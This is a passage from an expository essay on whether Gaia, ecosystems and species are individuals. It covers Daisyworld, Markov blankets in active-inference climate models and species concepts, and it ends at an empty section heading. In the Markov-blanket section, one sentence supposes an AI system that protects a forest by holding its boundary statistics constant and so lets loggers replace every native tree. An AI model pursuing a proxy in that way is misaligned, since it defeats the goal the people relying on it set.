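where *x* is the fraction of ground still bare and γ, the death rate, is 0.3. Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C.

The cover of each colour is steady when *x*β<sub>i</sub> equals γ. Both colours compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so when both survive they must grow equally fast. As the growth curve is symmetrical, the black daisies must then be as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it. Their temperatures differ by 20 × 0.5 = 10 degrees, which puts the black daisies at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. At those temperatures β is 0.918, so 0.3/0.918, or 33 per cent, of the ground stays bare and daisies cover the other 67 per cent. A brighter sun changes only the mix of colours:

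| Sun's brightness (*L*) | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | White cover | Black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 12% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 40% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 58% | 10% |

The bare planet warms by 30 degrees over this range, while the planet with daisies cools by 4 to 5 degrees. White daisies spread as the sun brightens because they are cooler than their rivals, and their spread cools the planet without any daisy aiming to do so.

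### Where the regulation fails

Wood and colleagues report that the two colours coexist only while *L* is between 0.75 and 1.38. Above that range only the white daisies survive, and the planet warms. At about *L* = 1.56 they start to die out. As they die the ground darkens, which heats the remaining daisies further, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to about 62 °C. Dimming the sun slightly does not bring them back. A few white daisies cannot cool a bare planet, so they can spread again only once *L* has fallen to about 1.22. Between 1.22 and 1.56, a planet with daisies and a bare one are both stable, and which one exists depends on the planet's history.

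The model's result holds under some changes to its assumptions. Watson and Lovelock added white clouds that form over black daisies, so that both colours cool the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature steadier than it would be on a lifeless planet.

Other changes to Daisyworld disrupt its temperature regulation more. If white daisies preferred colder conditions than black ones, they would cool the planet, benefit from the cold, spread and cool it further. Boyle uses this case to argue that natural selection could just as plausibly destabilize a planet as stabilize it. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* adds grey daisies with the same albedo as bare ground. The three colours cannot coexist, and for part of the range of solar luminosity the grey daisies take over and leave the planet at the temperature it would have without life. Lenton and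 Lovelock (2001) found that more variation in albedo can weaken the regulation, but that mutation followed by natural selection can extend its range.

Wood and colleagues call the original Daisyworld model a special case, uncommon in nature, because each daisy affects the planet's temperature in the same way as it affects the temperature of its own patch. A possible counterpart on Earth is marine algae that release dimethyl sulfide, a gas that helps clouds form and so makes the sky above them more reflective. For most organisms, what helps them locally is not linked to their effect on the climate. Daisyworld therefore shows that planetary regulation doesn't need a plan, but it gives little reason to expect that life on a real planet would regulate its environment.

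### Selection without offspring

Doolittle later changed his mind. From 2014 he argued that selection can act on things that never reproduce, provided some last longer than others for reasons other than luck. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) calls this selection by survival. For example, a population of 1,000 biospheres on separate planets might include 900 fragile ones, each with a 50% chance of surviving each billion years, and 100 robust ones, each with a 90% chance. After four billion years, about 56 fragile and 66 robust biospheres would remain, so the robust share would have risen from a tenth to more than half.

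Hermida and Okasha accept that this is a form of natural selection. But selection changes how common a type is within a population, and Earth has only one biosphere. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), Doolittle looks for the biosphere's rivals in the distant past. All known life descends from a single ancestor, a fairly sophisticated cell that must have had competitors whose lines died out. Its descendants may have outlasted those competitors because of traits they had in common. A shared genetic code let them acquire useful genes from one another, and a shared biochemistry made most of them edible to something else. Hermida and Okasha reply that any such rivals disappeared very early, whereas most of what the Gaia hypothesis tries to explain appeared much later.

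Doolittle also proposes nutrient cycles as the entities that persist. Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into forms that other organisms can use, and others return it to the air. Many species can fill each role, so the cycle outlasts any of them. Earth has several such cycles, so selection can act among them. However, cycles share steps and feed into one another, so it is hard to say where one ends, as with a forest. Boyle would count a cycle as a separate unit only if it has its own effect on climate or chemistry and that effect alters how long the cycle lasts. When oxygen built up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, versions of the cycles that worked in its presence displaced versions that did not. He concedes that this kept the planet habitable for the winners, but not necessarily for life as a whole.

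Another reply does not require rivals. In the 1940s the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a machine that rewired itself at random whenever one of its variables left a set range, until it found a stable arrangement. Life might work similarly. Organisms that ruined their own conditions would crash, and the survivors would start again until they hit on an arrangement that lasted. This would take luck, since any crash could end all life. If each had a one in ten chance of doing so, life would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

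Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, argues that the odds improve because each restart begins with genes and species from before the crash. He compares the biosphere to a gas molecule that moves at random among connected boxes of different sizes and spends most of its time in the largest. A diverse, productive biosphere has more possible arrangements than a poor one, so it corresponds to the larger box. In simulations that Lenton describes, such biospheres are also harder for a newly evolved species to disrupt, and crashes become rarer over time. Boyle doubts the assumption that diversity generally brings stability, which ecologists have long disputed.

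Hermida and Okasha deny that a series of resets is natural selection. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a school class in which every child is good at music. If the children all had music lessons from an early age, the lessons explain why these particular children are musical. If the school admits only children who pass a music exam, the exam explains why the class contains them rather than others. Hermida and Okasha compare natural selection to the exam and resets in a single biosphere to the lessons. They also point out that, with only one biosphere, nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its features or by chance, just as nobody can tell from one toss whether a coin is biased.

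This is a strong objection to calling planetary regulation an adaptation. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the biosphere regulates itself, because a system can maintain itself now whatever process produced it. Daisyworld, for example, keeps its temperature stable without any selection among planets. The Darwinian argument removes one reason to expect regulation on Earth, but whether regulation actually occurs here depends on Earth's history.

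### The record of the Earth

The Earth scientist Toby Tyrrell examined that history in *On Gaia* (2013) and concluded that life and its surroundings coevolve without life regulating them. Boyle summarizes his case. Life could explain the air's odd chemistry by affecting the air without regulating it. More life would probably grow on a slightly warmer planet with more carbon dioxide, which counts against Optimizing Gaia. New forms of life have harmed conditions for other life at least as often as they have improved them. Ice also covered most of the globe more than once, which is hard to reconcile with Homeostatic Gaia. Tyrrell attributes much of life's survival to luck.

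Defenders of Gaia reply that imperfect regulation is still regulation. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) goes further and treats breakdowns of regulation as part of how regulation arises. The problem is that both stability and catastrophe then count as evidence for Gaia. Lenton avoids this by making a prediction that could prove false. He predicts that upheavals caused by life should become rarer over time, whereas their frequency should stay the same if there is no tendency towards stability.

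The record partly supports him. Most types of metabolism had evolved by about three billion years ago, and new ones then appeared more slowly. Background extinction rates have fallen over the past half billion years or so. But global glaciations returned between 720 and 635 million years ago, after life had existed for more than three billion years, and Lenton admits that it is hard to say whether stability has increased overall. The evidence is also biased, because observers can evolve only on a planet that stayed habitable long enough to produce them. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) notes that selection by survival and resets without memory would make Gaia partly a result of this observer bias.

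Geological processes may account for some of the climate stability that Lovelock credited to life. *Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) describes how the weathering of silicate rock can steady the climate. Warmth speeds up the reactions that draw carbon dioxide out of the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) simulates an Earth on which life never appeared. Its climate stays stable as the planet's interior cools and the sun brightens. The model simplifies ocean chemistry, and it cannot show that life contributes nothing on the real Earth, but it makes Earth's long habitability weaker evidence that life kept the planet habitable.

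### The biosphere as an individual

The biosphere meets the test of extent better than a forest does. Lenton describes it as nearly closed to matter. A little material arrives from space, some hydrogen escapes, and the exchange with the Earth's interior through volcanoes is tiny compared with what circulates at the surface. The biosphere also easily meets Huneman's condition that there be more interaction within a system than between it and the outside.

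Gaia's edges are somewhat vague. *Resurrecting Gaia*, which models the biosphere as a system that acts to keep itself within expected states, extends it from about 100 miles below the surface to about 100 miles above. Drillers have found living microbes only a few kilometres down, so the lower limit could reasonably be much higher. Doolittle's lineage of all living things leaves out the air and rock. These choices rarely matter in practice, because all of them include every forest, reef and person. There is also no neighbouring biosphere to confuse with this one or to compete with it.

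It is harder to judge whether the biosphere maintains itself. Gravity holds the atmosphere in place, so the biosphere does not maintain its outer limit the way a cell maintains its membrane. Organisms do maintain the circulation of nutrients they depend on, and this is the best evidence for something like organizational closure on a planetary scale. It is still disputed whether they also stabilize the planet's temperature.

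Even if the biosphere does maintain itself, that would give people little guidance about what to protect. The biosphere survived global ice, the rise of oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then present, and the mass extinction that killed most of the dinosaurs. Someone who wanted only the biosphere to persist could accept the loss of every forest and every human being. Scientists who propose safe limits for Earth's systems aim more narrowly to keep the planet close to the conditions in which human societies developed.

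The biosphere, like a reef, fails the test of decision. Lovelock himself came to say that living things operate the feedback "automatically and unconsciously", in a definition quoted in the University of Michigan's *A Goddess of the Earth?*. The same is true of Daisyworld, where the temperature responds to the sun although nothing on the planet registers the planet's temperature or chooses a response to it.

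## Markov blankets around ecosystems

Some theorists think that the biosphere does register its surroundings and respond to them, in a very thin sense. They rely on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others built on Markov blankets. It divides the blanket into sensory and active states, which correspond to the passive and active sides of Critch's boundary. The inside and outside affect each other only through these states, but they can become correlated, so an observer could estimate the outside from the inside. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that the inside therefore appears to perform Bayesian inference, which means revising beliefs as evidence arrives. The active states appear to use those beliefs to keep the sensory states within the range the system needs to survive. Such a system appears to minimize free energy, which is roughly the mismatch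 between its beliefs and what it senses. A belief here is a statistical relation, like the one between the mercury in a thermometer and the air around it, and doesn't require a mind.

### A blanket for the climate

In *Future climates*, Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020) used active inference to restate the Gaia hypothesis. In their model, the internal states are the metabolic rates of the biosphere, and the external states are solar radiation at the Earth's surface. The sensory states are changes in global temperature driven by the oceans, and the active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and albedo. They claim that the climate's steady state depends on the Earth having this Markov blanket, and they call the result a form of "planetary autopoiesis", or self-production.

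*An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* (Rubin, Heins and colleagues, 2026) simulates the idea with four variables. Biomass is the internal state, surface temperature the sensory state and atmospheric carbon dioxide the active state. The external state is net solar radiation, the sunlight that remains after the planet has reflected some of it, so albedo is now part of the external state instead of an active state. In the model, biomass grows best near a certain temperature. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide, while rock weathering and the burial of organic matter remove it, and biomass speeds up both processes. Carbon dioxide and sunlight warm the surface, and as ice melts the planet absorbs more sunlight. Biomass and sunlight never act on each other directly, so temperature and carbon dioxide form a blanket between them.

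The researchers ran the model 100 times for 200,000 simulated years and analysed the second half of each run. They fitted a formula that estimates net radiation from biomass, and its estimates correlated with the actual values at 0.88. After they pushed the surface temperature to 47 °C or 17 °C, it returned to its usual level in about 750 and 500 years respectively. They interpret these results as an elementary form of agency.

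A simpler explanation for much of the correlation is that biomass and net radiation both respond to temperature. The sun's output is constant within each run, and net radiation varies mainly because ice responds to temperature. Biomass and radiation would therefore move together even if life had no effect on the climate. One of the paper's own tests supports this. When Rubin and colleagues removed both terms through which biomass affects carbon dioxide, the correlation fell only to 0.74. They do not count that case as active inference, because the fitted relation between biomass and radiation changed sign. In another test, they disconnected biomass from the climate in both directions, and the correlation dropped to zero, as it must for two unconnected variables.

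The recovery from heat is also weak evidence that life regulates the model's climate. A hot surface radiates more heat whatever lives on it, and in the simulation the temperature recovers long before carbon dioxide does. The fall in carbon dioxide after the hot shock must come from rock, which weathers faster when it is warm. Rubin and colleagues attribute the fall to the response of biomass, but biomass shrinks after the shock, which in their equations slows the removal of carbon dioxide.

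Rubin and colleagues derived the blanket from equations, not from measurements of the Earth. The equations leave out the fact that plants grow by absorbing sunlight, and that a dark forest absorbs sunlight that snow would reflect. Including either effect would make biomass and net radiation interact directly. (In Daisyworld, the second effect does all the regulating.) In the older model they started from, temperature completely determined net radiation, so there was no independent external state. To create one, they let radiation lag slightly behind temperature and added random noise, a step they call a "mathematical expediency". They present the model as an exploratory tool and acknowledge that it omits clouds and ocean circulation.

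### A lake with three variables

Suppose an ecologist wants to test whether the surface of a lake acts as a Markov blanket between the weather and the algae below. On many summer days, she records an index of the weather (*W*), the surface temperature (*S*) and the density of algae (*A*). Weather and surface temperature correlate at 0.8, and surface temperature and algae at 0.7. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the surface is a perfect blanket exactly when weather and algae correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Anyone who knows the surface temperature then learns nothing more about the algae from the weather.

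Suppose that weather and algae in fact correlate at 0.70. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains once the surface is known, is

$$r_{WA\cdot S} = \frac{0.70 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.7^2)}} \approx 0.33$$

and the information that leaks past the surface is

$$I(W;A \mid S) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - r_{WA\cdot S}^2\right) \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

When the surface isn't measured, the weather provides about 0.49 bits of information about the algae. The surface therefore accounts for all but about one sixth of that information. Critch's infiltration uses the same kind of quantity but compares one moment with the next.

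The leak has several possible causes. Sunlight passes through the surface and feeds the algae directly, and rain washes nutrients into the lake through a stream. A poor thermometer could also produce the same number. If its readings correlate with the true surface temperature at only 0.89, the true correlations are about 0.89 between weather and surface and 0.78 between surface and algae. Their product is about 0.70, so the true surface temperature would be a perfect blanket even though the recorded temperature leaks.

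Delayed responses are a further difficulty. If algae take a week to respond to warmth, last week's weather helps to predict them even when today's surface temperature is known. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead explain that a blanket of this kind is a property of the variables' histories. Even if a system's inside and outside never interact directly, its long-run statistics will usually show no blanket. Ecologists should therefore compare whole records of the lake instead of pooling separate days.

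Even a correlation of exactly 0.56 would not show whether the surface warms the algae or the algae warm the surface, as dense blooms can do by absorbing sunlight. It also would not make the algae the inside of anything, since the surface separates the algae from the weather and either one could equally be called the inside.

### Maps and boundaries

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that theorists of active inference confuse a feature of a model with a boundary in the world. They distinguish Pearl blankets, Judea Pearl's original statistical tool for building models, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be physical boundaries between systems and their surroundings. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for Friston blankets. Defenders of the theory must therefore either keep Pearl's notion, which doesn't settle where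 organisms or minds end, or add assumptions about the world, in which case their conclusions about boundaries depend on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

Bruineberg and colleagues mention the Gaia application only in passing, but their dilemma fits it well. Rubin and colleagues treat the atmosphere as part of the Earth's boundary because life has produced and modified the atmosphere over geological time. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns self-production and would be equally strong without any appeal to Markov blankets.

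Caspar Montgomery and Inês Hipólito accept the modest notion. In *Resurrecting Gaia* they treat blankets as tools for telling connected things apart, as people distinguish countries from continents without thinking them truly separable. They then draw a blanket around the whole biosphere which differs from both of Rubin's:

| States | *Future climates* | *Resurrecting Gaia* | Rubin and colleagues |
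|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Metabolic rates of the biosphere | Physical and living processes of the biosphere | Biomass |
| Sensory | Ocean-driven changes in temperature | Effects of the sun, the moon, meteors and the Earth's interior | Surface temperature |
| Active | Greenhouse effect and albedo | The Earth's gravity, magnetic field and radiation | Carbon dioxide |
| External | Solar radiation at the surface | Everything beyond the biosphere | Net solar radiation at the surface |

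Gravity appears here among the biosphere's actions, although the Earth would have gravity without life. The three partitions need not contradict one another, because they serve different purposes, but they place the boundary of the biosphere in three different places.

The number of variables matters as well as their roles. When Rubin and colleagues used separate temperature, biomass and radiation variables for high and low latitudes, the correlation between estimated and actual radiation fell from 0.88 to 0.41 at high latitudes and 0.15 at low ones, even with the most balanced settings they tried. The ecologist at the lake could stop two leaks by adding the stream and the incoming light to the blanket. If she keeps adding variables, more of the lake becomes part of the blanket, leaving less inside it.

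Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, welcomes this flexibility. He argues that the boundaries the Markov property picks out in living things are neither unique nor fixed, and that a good account of minds should allow for several. The same approach suits a lake, which has different limits for heat, nutrients and fish. Once someone specifies which of these she cares about, where that limit lies is a factual question. But the answer depends on her choice, so a lake with many blankets does not pass the test of extent in the way that a cell does. An AI system would need to learn which limits matter from the people who depend on the lake or study it.

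### Pebbles and provinces

A clear Markov blanket can surround something that isn't alive. A pebble's surface, for example, separates its interior from the river. *understanding agency through markov blankets*, a post on LessWrong, points out that rocks have sturdy boundaries but nobody would sensibly describe them as agents. *Answering Schrödinger's question*, a paper that defends Friston's theory, lists the surface of a cell as an example of a blanket, along with carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a province.

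Defenders of active inference reply that a Markov blanket alone does not make a system autonomous. *The Markov blankets of life* separates "mere" from "adaptive" active inference and reserves autonomy for the adaptive kind. Two pendulums that swing in time with each other show only mere active inference. Each can be described as tracking the other, but neither can change how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen next, the way a bacterium can when it swims towards food.

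This distinction excludes pebbles and pendulums, but it may also exclude ecosystems. In a drought, each tree in a forest closes the pores in its leaves and loses less water. The forest therefore loses less water, but only because its trees do, and it makes no further adjustment of its own. An ecosystem could meet the adaptive standard if interactions among its members changed its exchanges with the outside in a way that no member's own behaviour explains. Rubin and colleagues claim something like this for the planet, but their model cannot establish it because most of the correlation remains even when life has no influence on the climate.

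### Following something that moves

Organisms move, and so do ecosystems over longer periods. A dune creeps inland with its grasses, and a forest shifts uphill as the climate warms. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a blanket cannot follow such movement. Suppose a model divides a field into small squares, with one variable for each square at each minute. If a hare always runs east at the same speed, one can list in advance the squares that will surround it at every minute. But if the hare runs from a fox, its position at the tenth minute depends on where the fox came from. Any fixed list of squares will include places where the hare might not be, or omit places where it might. Watching where the hare goes does not help, because a blanket is a feature of the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome.

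According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski had earlier made the same complaint about active inference, and three other alignment researchers disagreed with him. He withdrew his endorsement of the 2023 post after a commenter said he had defined blankets too narrowly. A blanket can also include quantities calculated from the model's variables, such as the temperature of the hare's skin, which is well defined wherever the skin is.

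The reply defeats the claim that blankets can never follow agents. However, Demski pointed out that such calculated quantities may lack a simple relation to causes and effects, which Critch needs to distinguish what enters a system from what leaves it. The commenter also conceded that the simplest set-up lacks a means of locating the agent. This gap is small for a hare, since everyone agrees where its skin is, but locating a forest's edge is the original problem. A variable such as "humidity at the forest's edge, wherever that is" makes sense only to someone who has already found the edge.

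### Detecting blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead try to close this gap with an algorithm that finds blankets without knowing in advance where they are. It starts from measurements of many small elements and sorts them into environment (*s*), blanket (*b*) and inside (*z*). *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the method to product design, sets out its core as a rule for how each group affects the others from one moment to the next:

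$$x(t) = A\,x(t-1) + \text{noise}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here *x* summarizes the state of the three groups, and each block of *A* gives the effect of one group on another. For example, *A*<sub>sb</sub> is the effect of the blanket on the environment. The two zeros mean that the environment and the inside have no direct effect on each other. The algorithm repeatedly estimates each element's label, estimates the hidden state *x* and adjusts the numbers in *A*, so that the model fits the data better while staying as simple as possible. An element's label can change over time, so the model can represent an object that moves or replaces its material.

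Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labels the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls), a burning fuse, a simple chaotic system and a simulated cell. The fuse is the most relevant to ecology because its flame travels and constantly consumes new material, much as a reef can grow on one side while it dies on the other. None of the four examples is an ecosystem. A forest would be much harder to label because its processes run from minutes to centuries, and few forests have instruments that record all of them.

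The method also assumes the zeros in *A*. The algorithm could still return the best available division into three groups if it were given data from the Mississippi floodplain, where one kind of forest gradually turns into another. The user would have to check whether that division fits much better than its rivals. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* notes that the method finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean. Beck and Ramstead describe a blanket as merely "a possible partitioning" of a system into two parts, and report that blankets always exist in the version of the theory that deals with histories. Finding one in a forest would therefore be little evidence that the forest is a special kind of thing.

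They also assign objects to types by how the objects' blankets behave, which matters more for protection. Two objects belong to the same type if their boundaries interact with the surroundings in the same way, whatever is inside. If a plantation exchanged water, heat and carbon dioxide with the air exactly as the old forest on the same site did, and those exchanges made up the blanket, the plantation and the forest would be the same type. An AI system that protected the forest by keeping its blanket statistics constant could therefore let loggers replace every native tree.

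### Adding self-maintenance

Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so stable blankets are not a feature of organisms. Allowing the blanket to change over time addresses part of her objection. But the flame on a fuse also has a changing blanket, and the flame does not build the cord that guides it. Distinguishing organisms from flames requires asking what produces the boundary, which leads back to organizational closure.

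The lake meets this condition poorly. A glacier may have dug its basin, rain and streams fill it, and the algae build neither the basin nor the surface that separates them from the weather. A forest does better because it grows its own canopy, but a change of soil, a past fire or a farmer's fence often determines where the trees stop. A reef builds its own limestone but relies on larvae from elsewhere. If closure requires a system to produce its whole boundary, all three fail, as does almost every other ecosystem. If a system has to produce only some of the important constraints, the forest and the reef pass, but someone has to decide how many are enough.

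A weaker notion of self-maintenance would include more systems. Rubin, Da Costa and Friston (2021), in *Earth system resilience through planetary active inference*, describe the Earth's resilience as the "self-maintenance" of a steady state, meaning that the system returns to its usual range after random disturbances. By that standard, both the lake and a stone beside it maintain themselves whenever they cool down after a hot week.

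Markov blankets may still help people who protect ecosystems decide where to intervene. If the correlation between weather and algae in a lake disappears once an ecologist accounts for nutrients in the stream that feeds it, she has evidence that rain affects the algae partly through the stream. She could then ask farmers upstream to use less fertilizer, whether or not the lake has a boundary of its own.

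## Species and legally protected populations

Wolves in Minnesota and wolves in Spain belong to one species, although they never meet and no surface encloses them. Many environmental laws protect species by name. Yet biologists offer more than twenty definitions of "species", and philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a species is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains. Both disputes bear on whether a species' boundaries are arbitrary, and therefore on what a promise to protect that species covers.

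### The argument that species are individuals

Philosophers traditionally treated a species as a kind, like gold. Everything with gold's atomic structure is gold, and that structure explains gold's melting point. Evolution makes it unlikely that tigers have a comparable defining trait. Mutation could remove any given trait from some future tiger, and other cats inherit many of the same traits from ancestors they share with tigers.

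Michael Ghiselin, an American biologist, proposed in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual, in the sense that organisms are its parts, not that it is itself an organism. He compared species to firms. A tiger is part of its species in the way that an employee is part of Toyota. On this view, the name of a species is a proper name, like "Canada", and the species has no instances and no defining properties.

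The philosopher David Hull gave the best-known argument for this view in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Species evolve, in the sense that natural selection can make a rare trait common.
2. Selection can do this only if parents pass the trait on to their offspring.
3. Inheritance links each generation to the next through particular births at particular times and places.
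4. A species is therefore a continuous piece of history, and its organisms are parts of it.

Copper can occur anywhere in the universe, but on Hull's view an animal on a distant planet that looked and behaved exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, because it would have no tiger ancestors. The encyclopedia entry compares this to a family, where a boy's best friend may look just like him without being his brother.

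Hull added that no law of nature is about a particular species. "Copper conducts electricity" is true everywhere and always, but "swans are white" proved false when Europeans found black swans in Australia. Even if every swan had been white, that would have been an accident of history. This is what one would expect if species are individuals, since there are no laws about Napoleon or the Moon either.

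The point about laws is the weaker of Hull's two arguments, because a kind whose members only tend to resemble one another would not support strict laws either. The argument from evolution shows that the organisms in an evolving species must be connected by descent, but the members of a kind could also happen to be connected in this way. Crane, in *On the Metaphysics of Species*, finds the standard arguments for the general claim that species are individuals unconvincing, though she thinks that some definitions of "species" do imply it.

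### Sets, clusters and missing gene flow

Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that species are sets of organisms, which can be continuous in space and time or scattered. On this view, a species evolves when its later members differ from its earlier ones. One of his examples is a whiptail lizard, *Cnemidophorus tesselatus*, whose members are all female and reproduce without mating. It arose when two other species hybridized. If it died out and the same two species produced it again, Kitcher thought biologists could reasonably call the new lizards the same species, whereas Hull would have to call them a new one.

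The encyclopedia entry objects that taxonomists do not recognize species by structure alone. Males and tree-nesting animals are both genuine biological kinds, but each group includes members of more than one species. This objection is stronger against Kitcher's general account than against his lizard example, in which the lizards have the same parent species each time.

Richard Boyd defended a looser notion of kinds, on which a species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of shared causes, such as interbreeding, common patterns of development and similar surroundings. No single property is essential. Someone who knows that Lizzy is a dog can predict that she probably has four legs, but she is still a dog if she has three. However, members of a species also differ in stable ways, as caterpillars differ from butterflies and hens from cocks. The causes that keep the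 properties together also vary between regions and over time. Biologists usually appeal to descent to explain why organisms with different traits and surroundings belong to one species, whereas Boyd's account ultimately relies on similarity.

Hull's argument from descent makes a species a connected thing, but it doesn't show what keeps the parts together now. The obvious candidate is gene flow, the movement of genes between populations when animals migrate and breed or when pollen and seeds travel. In 1969 Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven argued in *Differentiation of Populations* that gene flow in nature is often too rare to unite a species, and that populations often stay alike because they face similar conditions. Some organisms have no gene flow of the usual kind. Biologists have never found a male bdelloid rotifer, for example, although these microscopic animals live in ponds all over the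 world.

A standard model by the geneticist Sewall Wright gives a sense of how much gene flow is enough. It imagines many populations of *N* breeding animals, in each of which a fraction *m* arrives from elsewhere every generation. The share of genetic variation that lies between populations, instead of within them, settles at about

$$F_{ST} \approx \frac{1}{1+4Nm}$$

The product *Nm* is the number of migrants per generation. With ten migrants, about 2 per cent of the variation lies between populations. The figure rises to 20 per cent with one migrant and 71 per cent with one every ten generations. The formula applies only to genes that selection does not affect, and it contains no threshold at which one species becomes two.

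Defenders can reply that isolated populations still share a history, but if common descent is enough to make an individual, the whole tree of life is one too. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *what is an individual* notes a related criticism, that species do not seem to be functionally integrated in the way an organism is. It adds that the biologist Ernst Mayr pressed this criticism even though he regarded species as integrated gene pools. Species such as the gray wolf, whose populations exchanged genes across continents, have some claim to integration, while the case for counting a rotifer species as an individual rests on ancestry alone.

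### A ring of salamanders

Definitions of "species" conflict most visibly where one species is splitting into two. *Ensatina eschscholtzii*, a lungless salamander, lives in the mountains around California's Central Valley, which is too hot and dry for it. In 1949 the biologist Robert Stebbins proposed that its ancestors had spread south from northern California along both sides of the valley. Those near the coast became plain brown or orange, and those inland became blotched. Neighbouring populations interbreed at many places around the valley, but in the mountains of southern California the plain and blotched forms live side by side and seldom produce hybrids.

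Mayr's biological species concept defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. This definition is hard to apply to a ring of salamander populations in which neighbours interbreed but the two southern forms generally do not, even where they meet. If a chain of interbreeding neighbours is enough, the whole ring is one species. If the animals must interbreed where they meet, the southern forms are two species, but nobody can say where around the ring one gives way to the other. If fire destroyed the northern populations and broke the chain, the southern forms would clearly be two species, even though neither had changed.

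In his 1983 formulation of the phylogenetic concept, Joel Cracraft defined a species as the smallest group of organisms that share a line of descent and that biologists can tell apart from other such groups. *Ensatina* has seven named subspecies, mostly distinguished by colour, and several could qualify as species under this definition. The herpetologist Richard Highton argued in 1998 that the genetic data support dividing *Ensatina* into multiple species. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues found that studies using the phylogenetic concept recognized almost 50% more species than studies using other concepts.

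Leigh Van Valen's 1976 ecological concept treats a species as a lineage with its own way of surviving. The blotched salamanders are hard to see on the forest floor, whereas a yellow-eyed form near San Francisco Bay looks like the local poisonous newts, and predators seem to avoid it. These different defenses suggest at least two species. But all these salamanders hunt small invertebrates in damp ground, so a biologist who compares diets instead of defenses may find only one.

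Later genetic work, much of it by David Wake and colleagues, complicates Stebbins's picture. Populations around the ring appear to have been isolated for long periods before meeting again, so genes never flowed steadily from one end to the other. This weakens the case for a single species but does not show where to divide the populations into separate ones.

Hull could accept all this, since an individual can have vague edges, as a hydra does while it buds. But a conservation agency has to decide whether the blotched salamanders of southern California are a separate species or part of a ring that continues further north, because that determines whether their disappearance would be an extinction or the loss of a local population.

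### Whether a species can suffer harm

Holmes Rolston, an American philosopher, argued in *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985) that extinction is worse than the deaths of individual organisms. Every organism dies, but a species replaces its dead and so keeps a form of life going over millions of years. He called ending a species "superkilling". He defended the shooting of feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save rare native plants. Anyone who counts only the welfare of individual organisms will find this hard to accept, because goats, unlike plants, can suffer.

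Rolston's critics deny that a species has any welfare to protect. Joel Feinberg wrote in 1974 that a whole collection, as such, cannot have beliefs or desires, and Peter Singer makes a similar point about consciousness. Rolston can answer that a tree has no desires either, yet people still understand what it means to damage one. *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (2006), by Ronald Sandler and Judith Crane, rejects the idea that a species has a good of its own, distinct from the good of its members. A tree serves itself when it closes wounds in its bark, but when wolves breed, it is hard to find anything the species does beyond what the wolves do.

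That objection would hold even if Hull were right that species are individuals, because a pebble is an individual and nothing is good or bad for it. A species therefore does poorly on the test of maintenance, as does a forest whose response to drought is only the sum of its trees' responses.

But someone could end a toad species by keeping its males and females in separate, comfortable ponds until they all died of old age. Nothing would have pierced a toad's skin, and perhaps no toad would have suffered. Toads that were never conceived cannot be harmed, so anyone who thinks the extinction is a serious loss has to locate that loss in the species itself, in the importance of toads to other creatures and to people, or in the world's having less in it.

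Loss of genetic diversity raises the same question less abruptly. If a population has an effective size *N*<sub>e</sub>, roughly the number of animals that contribute equally to the next generation, the fraction of its original diversity that remains after *t* generations is on average

$$\frac{H_t}{H_0} = \left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 per cent of its genetic diversity each generation and 18 per cent in twenty generations. This can happen while the number of living animals grows, if most of them are close relatives. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexican Gray Wolf Recovery Requires Three Science-based Reforms* (2026) reports that the Mexican wolf, a small southwestern subspecies of the gray wolf, has become less rare while its genetic diversity has declined, and that some wolves have inbreeding defects such as fused toes. The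 Center campaigns against the shooting of wolves, so its account of the causes is partisan, but the way a growing population can lose diversity is standard genetics.

The wolves' fused toes are easier to describe as damage to the population than as harm to the individual wolves, though Feinberg could call those wolves the victims. If their parents had chosen other mates, different wolves would have been born, so the affected wolves would not have been better off. Rolston and his critics still disagree about whether damage to the population wrongs anyone.

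### The "dire wolves" of 2025

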